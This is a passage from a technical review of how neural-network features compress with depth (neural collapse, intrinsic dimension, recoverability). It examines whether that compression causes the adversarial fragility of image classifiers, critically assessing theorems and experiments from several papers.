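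Wang and colleagues proved how the two measures change with depth in deep linear networks, whose layers do nothing but multiply by a weight matrix: $f(x) = W_L\cdots W_1x$. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix could, but its features still change from layer to layer. The theorem covers networks trained with squared error to output 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. It assumes the following:

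- The images are nearly orthonormal. Their lengths are close to 1, the inner product of any two is at most $\theta/(nK)$ in size, with $\theta < 1/4$, and each image has at least as many values as there are training images.
- The weights have minimum norm. Of all the matrices that fit the training labels exactly, the product $W_L\cdots W_1$ is the smallest.
- The weights are balanced, $W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1} = W_lW_l^\top$, so successive layers stretch by the same amounts. The last layer may deviate by up to $\delta$.
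- The weights are nearly low-rank. Each hidden layer has $K$ large stretching factors (singular values) and $K$ small ones, and all the rest lie at or just below a number $\varepsilon < 1$.

Under these assumptions, and if $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are small enough,

$$\frac{q}{a} \;\le\; \frac{C_{l+1}}{C_l} \;\le\; a\,q, \qquad q = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{n^{1/L}},$$

where $a$ approaches $2^{1/L}$ as $n$ grows. (The upper bound is twice as large for the first layer.) So $C_l$ falls geometrically, by a factor of roughly $q$ per layer.

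The factor is easy to derive when the images are exactly orthonormal. To send $n$ orthonormal images to the same output, the network must stretch their common direction by $\sqrt n$. Because the layers are balanced, they share this stretch equally, so each layer stretches the class directions by $n^{1/(2L)}$. Each layer also multiplies the other directions, in which images of the same class differ, by about $\varepsilon$. Dividing the square of the second factor by the square of the first gives $\varepsilon^2/n^{1/L}$. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, with six layers, ten images per class and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, this is about 0.06, so each layer shrinks $C_l$ roughly sixteenfold.

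In this setting, $\varepsilon$ is the scale of the weights before training. Gradient descent increases the stretch along the class directions and leaves most other directions unchanged. The network compresses each class because its initial weights were small, not because training found and suppressed the differences between images in the same class.

The result for discrimination is weaker:

$$1-D_l \;\le\; 32\,s\left(1+\frac{L-1-l}{L}\right)+\eta_n, \qquad s=\theta+4\delta,$$

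where $\eta_n$ vanishes as $n$ grows. The guaranteed minimum of $D_l$ therefore rises linearly with depth, but a quantity can stay above a rising line without rising linearly itself. The bound also says little unless the data are very close to orthogonal. $D_l$ is never negative, so even at the last hidden layer the bound is informative only if $s$ is below 1/32. If $\theta$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the guaranteed minimum is close to 1 at every layer and leaves almost nothing to gain with depth. The evidence for a linear rise is therefore mainly experimental: in six-layer linear networks, Wang and colleagues saw $D_l$ climb in a nearly straight line.

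Photographs do not satisfy the assumptions about the data. CIFAR-10 has about 16 times as many training images as values per image, and any two photographs tend to have a large inner product because raw pixel values are never negative. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real data may violate the assumptions, and they tested whether the pattern still holds on CIFAR-10. They trained a fully connected network of eight layers and a hybrid with three nonlinear layers followed by five linear ones. In both, $C_l$ fell and $D_l$ rose with depth, more smoothly in the hybrid. A linear classifier trained on features from the first few layers could already fit the training images almost perfectly, which may be why linear layers can replace the later nonlinear ones. Neither network has convolutional layers, so these results are only indirect evidence about VGG and ResNet.

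A newer theory, presented in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (Gawade, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), derives the geometric fall without assuming what the trained weights look like. It calculates the most probable features of a trained linear network from its data and architecture. With $L$ hidden layers of width $N$, the formula multiplies $C_l$ by about $1-r/N$ at each layer, and by about $e^{-rL/N}$ in total. Here $r$ depends on the data and, for wide networks, on depth and width only through $L/N$. Wider networks therefore compress less per layer, and doubling both depth and width leaves the total nearly unchanged. The theory does assume that the inner products between training images follow the same pattern for every class and for every image within a class. When Gawade and colleagues trained networks to check the formula, the first few layers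 compressed more slowly than it predicts. In a small nonlinear network, the deeper layers compressed more than an approximate version of the theory predicted. Both departures suggest that later layers contribute somewhat more than an equal share of the compression.

### Neural collapse and the law of data separation

In the last hidden layer, the pattern can approach an extreme known as neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. It appears when training continues after the network already classifies every training image correctly. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, a review of the subject, gives its four properties:

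- NC1: the features of each class gather at the class mean. The usual measure is $\frac1K\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{+})$, which goes to 0. The pseudo-inverse $\Sigma_B^{+}$ acts as an inverse within the directions in which the class means differ and ignores all others.
- NC2: measured from their overall mean, the class means have equal lengths and are spread as evenly as possible. The cosine between any two is $-1/(K-1)$, which for ten classes is an angle of about 96 degrees.
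- NC3: the final classifier's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's centred mean.
- NC4: the network gives the same answer as the class-centre classifier.

NC2 is compatible with $D_l = 1$. If the class means are orthogonal and equally long, subtracting their overall mean makes the cosine between every pair exactly $-1/(K-1)$.

Kothapalli explains why training might favour such a state. Replacing any network's outputs for all images of a class with their average cannot raise the average cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, so variation within a class never helps to lower it. This argument concerns the outputs and does not show how earlier layers produce the collapse. Much of the theory avoids that question by treating the last layer's features as free variables, and Wang and colleagues set out to answer it. All four properties also describe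 unattacked images, which leaves open whether collapse survives an attack.

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, followed a quantity like that of NC1 through the whole network. They call $Q_l = \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W^l(\Sigma_B^l)^{+})$ the separation fuzziness, and found that

$$Q_l \approx \rho^l Q_0$$

for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Most of their networks were fully connected, with 100 units per layer, and learned from 1,000 small images of clothing. In nine such networks the correlation between the layer number and the logarithm of $Q_l$ was between −0.997 and −1.000. In one with 20 layers $\rho$ was 0.818, so the fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers.

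Under this law, late features are the most compressed because they have passed through the most layers, although no late layer compresses by a larger fraction than an early one. With $\rho = 0.818$, every layer removes about 18% of the fuzziness that reaches it, so the first layer removes 18% of the original amount and the nineteenth only about 0.5%. The layers come to remove equal fractions during training. Before training, $Q_l$ may even rise with depth. The early layers then improve first, and the later ones catch up.

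The law is less exact for convolutional networks, which matter most here. He and Su found it in versions of AlexNet and VGG, but only when they carefully balanced depth, filter size, pooling and image size. In ResNets it holds only if one counts blocks instead of layers, and it was less clear in ResNet-18. The law disappeared when they removed batch normalisation.

$C_l$ and $Q_l$ look alike and both fall geometrically, but they can behave differently because $C_l$ counts all variation within a class, while $Q_l$ counts only variation in the directions that distinguish the classes. In the four-point example, images of the same class differ only in $x+y$ and the class means differ only in $x-y$, so $Q_l$ is zero in every row while $C_l$ falls from 1 to 1/16. He and Su note that linear transformations leave the fuzziness roughly unchanged, so the nonlinear parts of a network must produce their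 law, and the theorem about linear networks cannot explain it.

### Early expansion and late compression

A third way to describe the features is by their intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. A layer may output 200,000 numbers per image, but the features of real images fill only a thin, curved part of that 200,000-dimensional space. One can estimate the intrinsic dimension from distances between neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a radius $r$ grows as $r^d$, so including twice as many neighbours requires a radius $2^{1/d}$ times as large. This factor is 2 in one dimension and only 1.035 in twenty.

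*Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues, 2019) estimated the dimension of each class separately in a convolutional network for clothing images and a ResNet for CIFAR-10. The dimension rose in the early layers and fell in the late ones. Setting negative values to zero raised it by a factor of about 1.16, while the reductions came mainly from multiplication by the weights. A thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), found the same rise and fall in a 152-layer ResNet using 90,000 ImageNet images. Of the layers it sampled, layer 34 had the highest dimension, and the output had a dimension of about 20.

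Training appears to cause the late compression. It lowered the dimension of the final layers in the networks of Recanatesi and colleagues, and in the 152-layer ResNet the dimension of the late layers fell steadily for most of training. The cause of the early expansion is less clear. Recanatesi and colleagues found that convolutional layers raised the dimension even before training, at least when it was measured between close neighbours. In the untrained 152-layer ResNet, however, the dimension fell with depth, from 45 after the first convolution to 18, and the hump formed during the first 8 to 13 of the 90 passes through the training images.

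The expansion may also be only apparent, because the measured dimension can rise when the true one does not, as *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes. If one coordinate varies far more than all the others, the data look like a line and the estimate is close to 1. A layer that shrinks this coordinate exposes the others, and the estimate goes up. Overall brightness could be such a coordinate in photographs. *Prune and distill* (2022), which found a similar hump along the visual areas of the rat brain, reports a conjecture that early layers expand the dimension by removing low-level information such as luminosity and contrast. In the artificial dataset of *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, the measured dimension fell steadily with depth, with no hump.

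### What each layer keeps of its input

None of these measures shows how much of the image remains in a layer's features. To find out, researchers have trained decoders to rebuild the image from those features, recovering photographic detail from shallow layers and progressively less from deeper ones. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that such a reconstruction depends both on the information lost in every layer up to that point and on what the decoder has learned about how images usually look. They therefore asked how much of a layer's immediate input one can recover from its output.

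For each convolutional layer of nine ImageNet networks, Spiridonov and colleagues took one filter-sized patch of the layer's input from each of 48,000 images, passed it through the layer's weights, normalisation and activation function, and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch. They used 40,000 patches to fit the decoder and the rest to test it. Recoverability is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder reproduces:

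$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the input patches}} .$$

In all nine networks, recoverability was about 1.0 in the first layer with filters larger than 1×1. By the last such layer, it had fallen to between 0.1 and 0.4 in seven of them, including VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but only to 0.66 in MobileNetV2 and 0.79 in EfficientNet-B0.

Across the networks, the best cue to a layer's recoverability was not its position but a ratio: the number of directions its input occupies (the principal components that hold 98% of its variance) divided by the number of maps it outputs. This ratio was a better predictor than depth, which does not seem to be the main cause. Four layers in the same stage of ResNet-50 have the same shape, but their ratios were 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, and their recoverability was 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, respectively. The layer with the lowest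 ratio had the highest recoverability.

Training explains little of the loss of detail either. Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's weights with random ones and repeated the measurement. Trained weights usually preserved slightly less than random ones, but the difference, averaged over a network's layers, ranged only from −0.10 to +0.04. Most of the loss comes from a layer's shape and the input it receives. This weakens the idea that late layers lose detail because they have learned to discard whatever is irrelevant to the class.

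The results are quite different for CIFAR-10, the dataset behind much of the dispute. The last convolutional layer had a recoverability of 0.98 in VGG-16 and 0.93 in ResNet-18, compared with 0.75 and 0.49 in the same designs trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. The high CIFAR-10 values mean that the last layer retains nearly all of what reaches it, not nearly all of the image. By then the features probably occupy so few directions that even random weights preserve them. Any loss of image detail in these networks must happen mostly before the last layer.

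Recoverability is also a coarse measure of how a layer affects adversarial perturbations. The linear decoder gives only a lower limit on how much of the input can be recovered, since larger decoders recovered more from layers that compress their input. Large differences between patches also account for most of the variance, whereas adversarial perturbations are small. The standard deviation of pixel values is typically about a quarter of their range, so a change of 8/255 to every value amounts to less than 2% of their variance. A layer with an $R^2$ of 0.98 could therefore in principle erase such a change completely or pass it on in full.

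### The claim that shallow layers do the compressing

In *Analysis of functional neural codes of deep learning models*, Lee and Vijayan (2023) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that shallow layers compress features into a condensed space and deep layers expand them. The proposal mentioned earlier, that shallow layers give all images very similar codes, is based on this conclusion.

They studied ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, each at four stages from early to late. They reduced every feature map to a few statistics: its maximum, mean, standard deviation and centre of mass. They then trained a self-organising map on the resulting codes for 50,000 ImageNet images. A self-organising map is a grid of units, here usually 20 by 20, and each unit stores one typical code. For each image, training shifts the most similar stored code towards the image's code and shifts the codes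 of neighbouring units by a smaller amount. After training, nearby units store similar codes, so images that land close together on the grid have similar features.

In the early stages, the stored codes all pointed in nearly the same direction, and so did the codes for the centres of different classes. In the last stage, they pointed in more varied directions. A few principal components also explained more of the variance in early stages than in late ones. But images of the same class landed closer together on the grid as the stages got deeper.

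These observations fit those of Wang and colleagues. $D_l$ is low in early layers, where class centres point in similar directions, and rises as the centres spread apart with depth. The tighter grouping of same-class images resembles a falling $C_l$. Lee and Vijayan write that deep layers expand the features, while Wang and colleagues write that deep layers compress them, because the former mean the variety across all images and the latter mean the variety within a class. Full neural collapse on ImageNet would involve both expansion and compression, since the 1,000 class means would spread evenly over 999 principal components, making them as diverse as possible, while each class shrank to a point.

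Early features may be less uniform than Lee and Vijayan conclude, because their statistics discard far more from early stages than from late ones. In a standard ResNet-18, the first stage outputs 64 maps of 56 by 56, or 200,704 values, which they reduce to 256. The last stage outputs 25,088 values, which they reduce to 2,048. In an early layer, two images differ largely in where their edges and textures are, and four statistics per map record little of that. The angle between two codes can also be small because both contain a large shared part, as the class means do at the input of the four-point example. Lee and Vijayan acknowledge that their summary may not fully capture the information in the maps.

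### Three meanings of compression

Within-class compression, loss of information and direction compression can each occur without the others. In the four-point example, two layers reduce $C_l$ sixteenfold without losing any information, because doubling $x+y$ twice restores the original points exactly. Suppose instead that a layer keeps only $x$. Class A becomes 5 and 3, and class B becomes 3 and 1. $C_l$ is still 1, but one image from each class now has the feature 3, so no later layer can separate those two images.

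Direction compression means that the rest of the network classifies features using a direction that captures only a small part of the difference between two classes. This happens in the two-layer network of the previous section, where projecting the difference between the class means at $h_1$ onto the direction in which the score rises fastest leaves only 11% of its length. The first layer copies the input, so it has neither tightened the classes nor lost any information. The argument that late layers make a network fragile depends on direction compression.

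The share also depends on where it is measured. In the same network, it is 77% at $h_2$. In a fully collapsed network, it would be 100% at the last hidden layer, because NC3 aligns the classifier's weights with the class means. Such a network could still rely on a very small part of the difference between two classes in the input image. $C_l$, $D_l$, the intrinsic dimension and recoverability would not reveal this, because none of them accounts for how later layers use a layer's features.

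## The argument that compression makes late features easy to push across a class boundary

The case against late layers runs in four steps:

1. Late layers keep only a few of the directions in which images differ.
2. The network's decision depends only on those directions.
3. A small change to the image can move the features far along them.
4. Late layers are therefore where an attacker can most easily change the class.

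The two claims about directions are nearly true of any classifier with a few classes. The claim about small changes to the image distinguishes fragile networks from robust ones, and it concerns every layer between the image and the features, not only the late layers.

### Few directions

There is good evidence that late layers keep few directions. The output of the 152-layer ResNet had an intrinsic dimension of about 20, and in a fully collapsed network with ten classes, the class means differ in only nine directions. The final classifier has no other input, so its decision has to depend on those directions.

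*An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) presents fragility as an "unavoidable consequence" of this kind of compression. In *Trust but Verify*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2019) developed the mathematics by supposing that a classifier with $N$ input values computes $M$ intermediate numbers, with $M$ much smaller than $N$, and bases its answer on those alone. If a random linear map produces the $M$ numbers, an attacker can reach another class by changing the input by at most about $\sqrt{M/N}$ of the distance to that class. For MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits in ten classes, $\sqrt{10/784}$ is about 11%.

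Their second result is that, for any differentiable map from $N$ inputs to $M$ numbers, the worst small change to the input moves the $M$ numbers at least $\sqrt{N/M}$ times as far as a random change of the same length does on average. This is because, to first order, at most $M$ directions of the input affect the output, and a random change has on average a fraction $M/N$ of its squared length in those directions. For MNIST the factor is 8.9.

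Neither result explains why some classifiers are fragile and others are not. The factor of 8.9 applies to every differentiable classifier that computes ten scores from 784 pixels, including a very robust one. The 11% depends on the map being random. A random map discards most of the difference between two classes, but a well-chosen map can keep much of it. Which directions a map keeps matters more than how many. In the two-layer example, keeping only $x_1$ preserves 99.5% of the distance between the class means, while keeping only $x_2$, which is also one direction out of two, preserves 10%.

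### How far the features have to move

Other things being equal, within-class compression should make a class harder to leave. Take two classes whose means at layer $l$ lie a distance $\Delta$ apart, and let $\sigma$ be the spread of each class, the root-mean-square distance of its images from their mean. Features at a class mean must move $\Delta/2$ to reach the midpoint. For two classes $C_l = 4\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, so measured in spreads this distance is

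$$\frac{\Delta/2}{\sigma} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{C_l}} .$$

In the four-point example from the previous section, $C_l$ falls from 1 to 1/16 over two layers, and the distance to the midpoint grows from one spread to four.

The main objection to this argument is that the fragility comes from how sensitive the features are to small changes in the image, not from where the compressed classes lie. If a layer's classes are tight and well separated, a successful attack must move an image's features much further than features normally vary within a class. The attack barely changes the image, so the layers between the image and those features must magnify the change.

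A network can shrink the differences between cats while magnifying a perturbation, because the two involve different directions. $C_l$ measures only differences that occur among clean images. Two photographs of cats may differ in nearly every pixel and still have almost the same features. An attacker looks for a direction in which cats hardly differ, and a low $C_l$ does not limit how much the network stretches that direction.

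A network can compress its features without making the map sensitive. In the linear networks of Wang and colleagues, if there are $n$ images per class and all images are exactly orthonormal, the overall weight vector for each class is the sum of that class's images. At a training image, the gap between the right score and any other is 1, and the gradient of the gap has length $\sqrt{2n}$, so the boundary is $1/\sqrt{2n}$ away. This is exactly half the distance between the two class means in the input. No flat boundary separating the two classes can be further than this from every image in both, because it would then also be further than this from both means. So this network compresses each class to a point and is still as robust as a linear classifier can be on those images.

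Compressing the weights is more clearly harmful. Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied weight matrices in which a few rows or a few singular values dominate. Suppose a matrix stretches 100 directions by a factor of 1 each. The squares of its stretching factors add up to 100. If four directions share the same total, each has a factor of 5, and an attacker who finds one of them gets five times the effect. For an $h \times h$ matrix $W$ with $k$ dominant singular values, the theorem is

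$$\|W\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt h}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F .$$

Here $\|W\|_2$ is the largest singular value, or stretching factor, and $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The number $\epsilon$ is the share of the sum of the singular values that lies outside the $k$ largest, and $\beta$ is the relative drop from the largest singular value to the $k$-th. The bound is loose. For the matrix with four directions, it gives 25, while the true factor is 5.

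For a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues add a term for how well the directions that successive layers stretch align. In their experiments, networks with more compressible weights were more vulnerable, and adversarial training did not remove the effect. This is the best available link between compression and a map's sensitivity, but it concerns weights rather than the clustering of features, and it applies equally to compressible early and late layers.

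### A theory of the whole map

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, compare a network with the best possible classifier for the same data. They argue that the gap between tolerance to random changes and tolerance to worst-case changes, which Yi and colleagues measured, cannot explain fragility because the best classifier has it too. In their analysis of data with $d$ input values, the best classifier tolerates random changes of order $d$ and worst-case changes of order $\sqrt d$, while the network tolerates changes of order $\sqrt d$ and 1. The gap is a factor of $\sqrt d$ for both classifiers, but the network's worst-case tolerance is far lower.

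The paper's Theorem 1 uses $d$ random points in $d$ dimensions. Each coordinate is an independent standard normal number, and each point is its own class. Any two points lie about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so a nearest-point classifier tolerates any change to a point shorter than about $\sqrt{2d}/2$. The network in the proof is linear and outputs exactly 1 for a point's own class and 0 for every other class.

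Let $X$ be the matrix whose columns are the points, and $W$ the product of the network's weight matrices. The condition on the outputs is $WX = I$, which forces $W = X^{-1}$. Now write $X = QR$, where the columns $q_1, \dots, q_d$ of $Q$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and $R$ has only zeros below its diagonal. The last point is then

$$x_d = R_{1d}\,q_1 + R_{2d}\,q_2 + \dots + R_{dd}\,q_d ,$$

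and none of the other points has any component along $q_d$. Since the score for class $d$ must be 0 at all of those other points, it can respond only to $q_d$:

$$f_d(x) = \frac{q_d^\top x}{R_{dd}} .$$

The whole point has a length of about $\sqrt d$, but $R_{dd}$ is the size of a single standard normal number, about 0.8 on average, however large $d$ is. The attacker removes this component and corrects one other coordinate:

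$$e = (R_{d-1,d-1} - R_{d-1,d})\,q_{d-1} - R_{dd}\,q_d .$$

The score for class $d$ is now 0 and the score for class $d-1$ is 1, so the network no longer predicts class $d$. The distributions of the three random numbers in $e$ do not depend on $d$, and the length of $e$ is typically about 2. If $d$ is 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, the nearest-point classifier tolerates changes of length about 39.

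Within-class compression cannot be the cause here, because each class has a single point and $C_l$ is therefore zero even at the input. The network is fragile because its scores must be exactly 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and because there are as many points as dimensions. The scores $x_i^\top x$ are also linear, but they are roughly $d$ for the right class and much smaller for the others. For large $d$ they classify every point correctly and tolerate a change of about $\sqrt{2d}/2$, as much as the nearest-point classifier. The number of points matters because, with $d$ points in $d$ dimensions, the part of each point that is perpendicular to all the others is very short. With half as many points, its length would be about $\sqrt{d/2}$, and a network that hit the exact targets with the smallest possible weights would tolerate a change of order $\sqrt d$. Gao and colleagues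 justify the exact targets partly by saying that they make the analysis easier and that the predictions match networks they trained.

Theorem 6 has more bearing on within-class compression. Its dataset consists of $2^d$ points $x = Az$, where each entry of $z$ is +1 or −1 and $A$ is a random matrix with standard normal entries. The last entry of $z$ is the label, so each class contains $2^{d-1}$ points. To output exactly +1 or −1, as the theorem requires, a linear network must ignore the other $d-1$ entries of $z$, so its weight vector must be perpendicular to the first $d-1$ columns of $A$. As before, the weight vector must therefore lie along $q_d$, which now comes from the decomposition of $A$. The last column of $A$ carries the label and has a length of about $\sqrt d$, but only its component $R_{dd}$ along $q_d$ affects the output. A change of length $2R_{dd}$ along $q_d$ is therefore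 enough to switch the output between +1 and −1, although points of different classes are at least a distance of order $\sqrt d$ apart.

The compression argument works in this setting because the same weights that send $2^{d-1}$ different points to one output also leave the class difference with a component of about 1. The orthonormal images behave differently because their variation within a class is perpendicular to the difference between the class means, so a network can remove the variation without changing the difference. In Theorem 6, the variation within a class covers nearly all of the class difference, so removing it also removes most of what tells the classes apart. Photographs probably lie between these cases.

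These results don't show whether early or late layers are more vulnerable. The proofs depend only on the product of the weight matrices, and Theorem 4 extends the first result to any number of linear layers. The first layer could project the input onto $q_d$ and the rest pass the result on, or the projection could happen in the last layer. In both cases the network would compute the same function and be equally fragile.

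### The path argument and its tests

For nonlinear networks Gao and colleagues compare two routes from one class to another. Let $x_2$ be an image of class 2, $x_1$ the nearest image of class 1, and $g = f_2 - f_1$ the gap between the two scores. Along the straight line from $x_2$ to $x_1$, of length $L$, the gap changes by

$$D = \int_0^L \|\nabla g\|\cos\theta \; d\gamma ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the line. An attacker who always moves directly against the gradient wastes nothing on the angle, and achieves the same change over a shorter path of length $z$:

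$$D = -\int_0^z \|\nabla g\| \; d\gamma .$$

If the gradient has about the same length everywhere, $z$ is roughly $L$ times the average size of $\cos\theta$. In the two-layer example, $\cos\theta$ is 0.109. This matches the attack, which succeeds with a perturbation of size 0.11, while the best possible classifier would tolerate 1.0.

For a flat boundary, this relation is purely geometric, so a small $\cos\theta$ is equivalent to a short attack. The cosine therefore describes the fragility but does not explain why training leads to such a direction. Similarly, Gao and colleagues' Theorem 7 predicts a gap of order $\sqrt d$ for nonlinear networks if the gradients point in random directions relative to the class difference, but it does not explain why they would.

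The theory's predictions fit small linear networks well. Gao and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 3,000 units on data like those of Theorem 6, with $d = 12$. The predicted ratio is $R_{dd}$ divided by the length of the last column of $A$, and the measured ratio is the cosine between the trained weights and that column. Of 50 networks, 20 classified all the training points correctly, and in 18 of those the weights pointed close to the predicted direction. Across these 18, the predicted ratio averaged 0.328 and the measured ratio averaged 0.365. Excluding the other two makes the theory look slightly more accurate than it is. In a separate batch of ten accurate networks, one had a predicted ratio of 0.07 and a measured ratio of 0.78, so a network can classify every training point correctly without its weights pointing close to the fragile direction.

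Those ratios come from the weights, but Gao and colleagues also attacked nonlinear networks with $d = 17$. For the two classes, the smallest changes they found averaged 0.155 and 0.146 of the length of the last column, and the cosines were 0.153 and 0.150.

The tests on images are much weaker. For MNIST, Gao and colleagues took five pictures of a 7 and blanked out part of the upper stroke of each until a small convolutional network read it as a 1. They treated half the distance between the two pictures as the change the best classifier would tolerate. They then compared three numbers, here all as fractions of that half-distance except the cosine:

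| Picture | Smallest attack found | $\lvert\cos\theta\rvert$ at the original | Path estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

The cosine is close to the attack only for the first picture. The path estimate, which does better, is the first integral divided by the length of the gradient at the original picture. The fast gradient sign method, which generated the attacks, does not minimize the L2 length of the change, so shorter attacks may well exist.

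The ImageNet test used four photographs of English springers, each paired with its nearest Afghan hound. Along the lines between paired photographs, $\cos\theta$ was typically a few thousandths. The attacks were 5.80 to 5.87 long, or 6% to 7% of half the distance between the photographs. (Gao and colleagues print higher values for two of the four ratios, but those values do not follow from the printed lengths.) The plain cosine therefore underestimates the ratio by a factor of 20 or more, so the gradient's length must vary greatly along the line.

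The path estimate of 3% to 8% has the right order of magnitude. But it amounts to dividing the change in the score gap by the gradient at the starting image, much like a single step of DeepFool. Its success shows that the gradient is large relative to the score gap, which would also be true if sensitivity alone explained the attacks. The nearly equal lengths of the four attacks are also suspicious, since they may reflect the attack's step size more than the photographs.

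The 2026 conference paper is still titled *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, but a two-page version from the same year is titled *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*. The evidence better fits the second title, which presents compression only as a possible root cause.

### Do layers that lose more information do more damage?

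In *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020) ranked layers by vulnerability and connected the ranking to loss of information. For each layer, they trained a generator, a second network that turns the layer's features into a realistic picture containing what the classifier needs for its answer. They attacked an image, generated a picture from the attacked features at each layer, and ran the classifier on that picture. If the classifier still gave the right answer, the attack had not yet destroyed the relevant features at that layer. They measured a layer's vulnerability as the drop in accuracy from the previous layer, or from 100% for the first layer.

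The pictures changed gradually. On MNIST, an attacked 0 became a 6 over several layers and kept most of its original strokes. In a VGG-16 that classified faces by gender, the early layers altered eyes, noses and beards, and the deeper layers altered hair and background.

For a seven-layer MNIST network under a 40-step attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, Zheng and colleagues' accuracies give these drops in percentage points:

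| Layer | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 47.4 | 4.9 |
| Convolution 2, with max pooling | 26.3 | 1.1 |
| Convolution 3 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| Convolution 4, with max pooling | 11.7 | 1.3 |
| Fully connected 1 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Fully connected 2 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Fully connected 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Zheng and colleagues single out the first, second and fourth convolutions and the first fully connected layer. Two of these four layers contain max pooling, which discards three of every four values. The attack changed which value was largest in 40.9% of cases in the first pooling layer and 18.1% in the second. They suggest that the other two layers lose information because they change its format, one from an image to feature maps and the other from feature maps to a single list.

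This is poor support for blaming late layers. With standard training, the first two layers account for 74 of the roughly 97 points lost, and the last two for less than one. If information loss makes layers vulnerable, it does so mostly near the image. Information loss is also a doubtful explanation for the drop at the first convolution. Zheng and colleagues did not measure how much information each layer loses, and in the ImageNet networks of Spiridonov and colleagues, the first convolution lost almost none. The 47.4-point drop at Zheng and colleagues' first convolution also includes any mistakes the generator makes, because the calculation starts from 100% rather than from the generator's accuracy on clean images.

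In a follow-up experiment, Zheng and colleagues replaced max pooling with average pooling, which uses all four values, and trained both versions adversarially. Under 100 steps of PGD, the MNIST network's accuracy rose from 82.0% to 87.5%. On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, from 45.7% to 47.1% for VGG-16 and from 51.7% to 52.6% for a WideResNet. Average pooling may have helped because it loses less information or because it is less sensitive to changes in its inputs. If an attacker changes one of four values, the maximum can change by the full amount, while the average changes by a quarter of it. If the attacker changes all four, the average moves by at most half the L2 norm of the change. The next layer can make up for this with larger weights, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. It also provides little evidence about networks with standard training, because Zheng and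 colleagues compared only adversarially trained ones.

### An analogy with compressed images

Compressing the image itself, as in a JPEG file, is loosely comparable to compressing features inside a network. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, attacked images either before or after compression. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 8.5% when they compressed the images first and then applied a one-step attack. When they attacked first, compression raised accuracy from 23.4% to 45.9%, presumably by removing part of the perturbation. They also sampled points around 100 correctly classified images and found that stronger compression shrank the region that the classifier labelled correctly.

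Attacking an image after JPEG compression is like changing a network's late features directly, and attacking it before compression is like an ordinary attack on the network's input. If a network behaved like a JPEG encoder, compression in its layers would make hidden-layer perturbations more dangerous and ordinary attacks less dangerous. But a trained layer can keep or even magnify the detail that an attacker changes, whereas JPEG follows fixed rules designed to preserve what people notice.

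The size of the effect is uncertain even for images. Evans and colleagues report accuracy under the plain one-step attack as 23.4% in one place and 10.0% in another, and the second figure would leave little amplification. Their default settings also give attacks on compressed images larger budgets. In their theoretical argument, they divide the score margin by the Lipschitz constants and call the result the largest perturbation a classifier can tolerate, but their reasoning shows only that the classifier can tolerate at least that much.

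### Networks that have learned nothing

Learned compression cannot be the root cause of all fragility, because random convolutional networks are fragile too, as Daniely and Mehalel proved. Their proof shows how this comes about without any learning. The networks have two classes, and the sign of a single output $H$ decides between them. For an input whose values are at most 1 in size, three things hold with high probability:

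- The output is small: $|H(x)| \le a$ for some constant $a$.
- The gradient at $x$ has a length of at least $C$, also a constant.
- Within a distance $2a/C$ of $x$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$.

An attacker who follows the gradient for a distance $2a/C$ therefore always has a slope of at least $2C/3$, and changes the output by at least $4a/3$, which is more than $a$, so the sign flips. This distance does not grow with the number of input values $d$, while the length of a typical image grows as $\sqrt d$, so the ratio of the necessary change to the image's length is of order $1/\sqrt d$.

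No single layer in these networks is obviously responsible for the vulnerability. Much of the proof shows that each random convolution has all its stretching factors between two positive constants, so it neither stretches any direction enormously nor nearly erases one. The proof requires a fixed depth, smooth activation functions, and a number of maps that doesn't grow too much from layer to layer, whereas VGG's first layer goes from 3 colours to 64 maps. For fully connected random networks, earlier proofs also cover the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero, and the latest of them needs no assumption about width.

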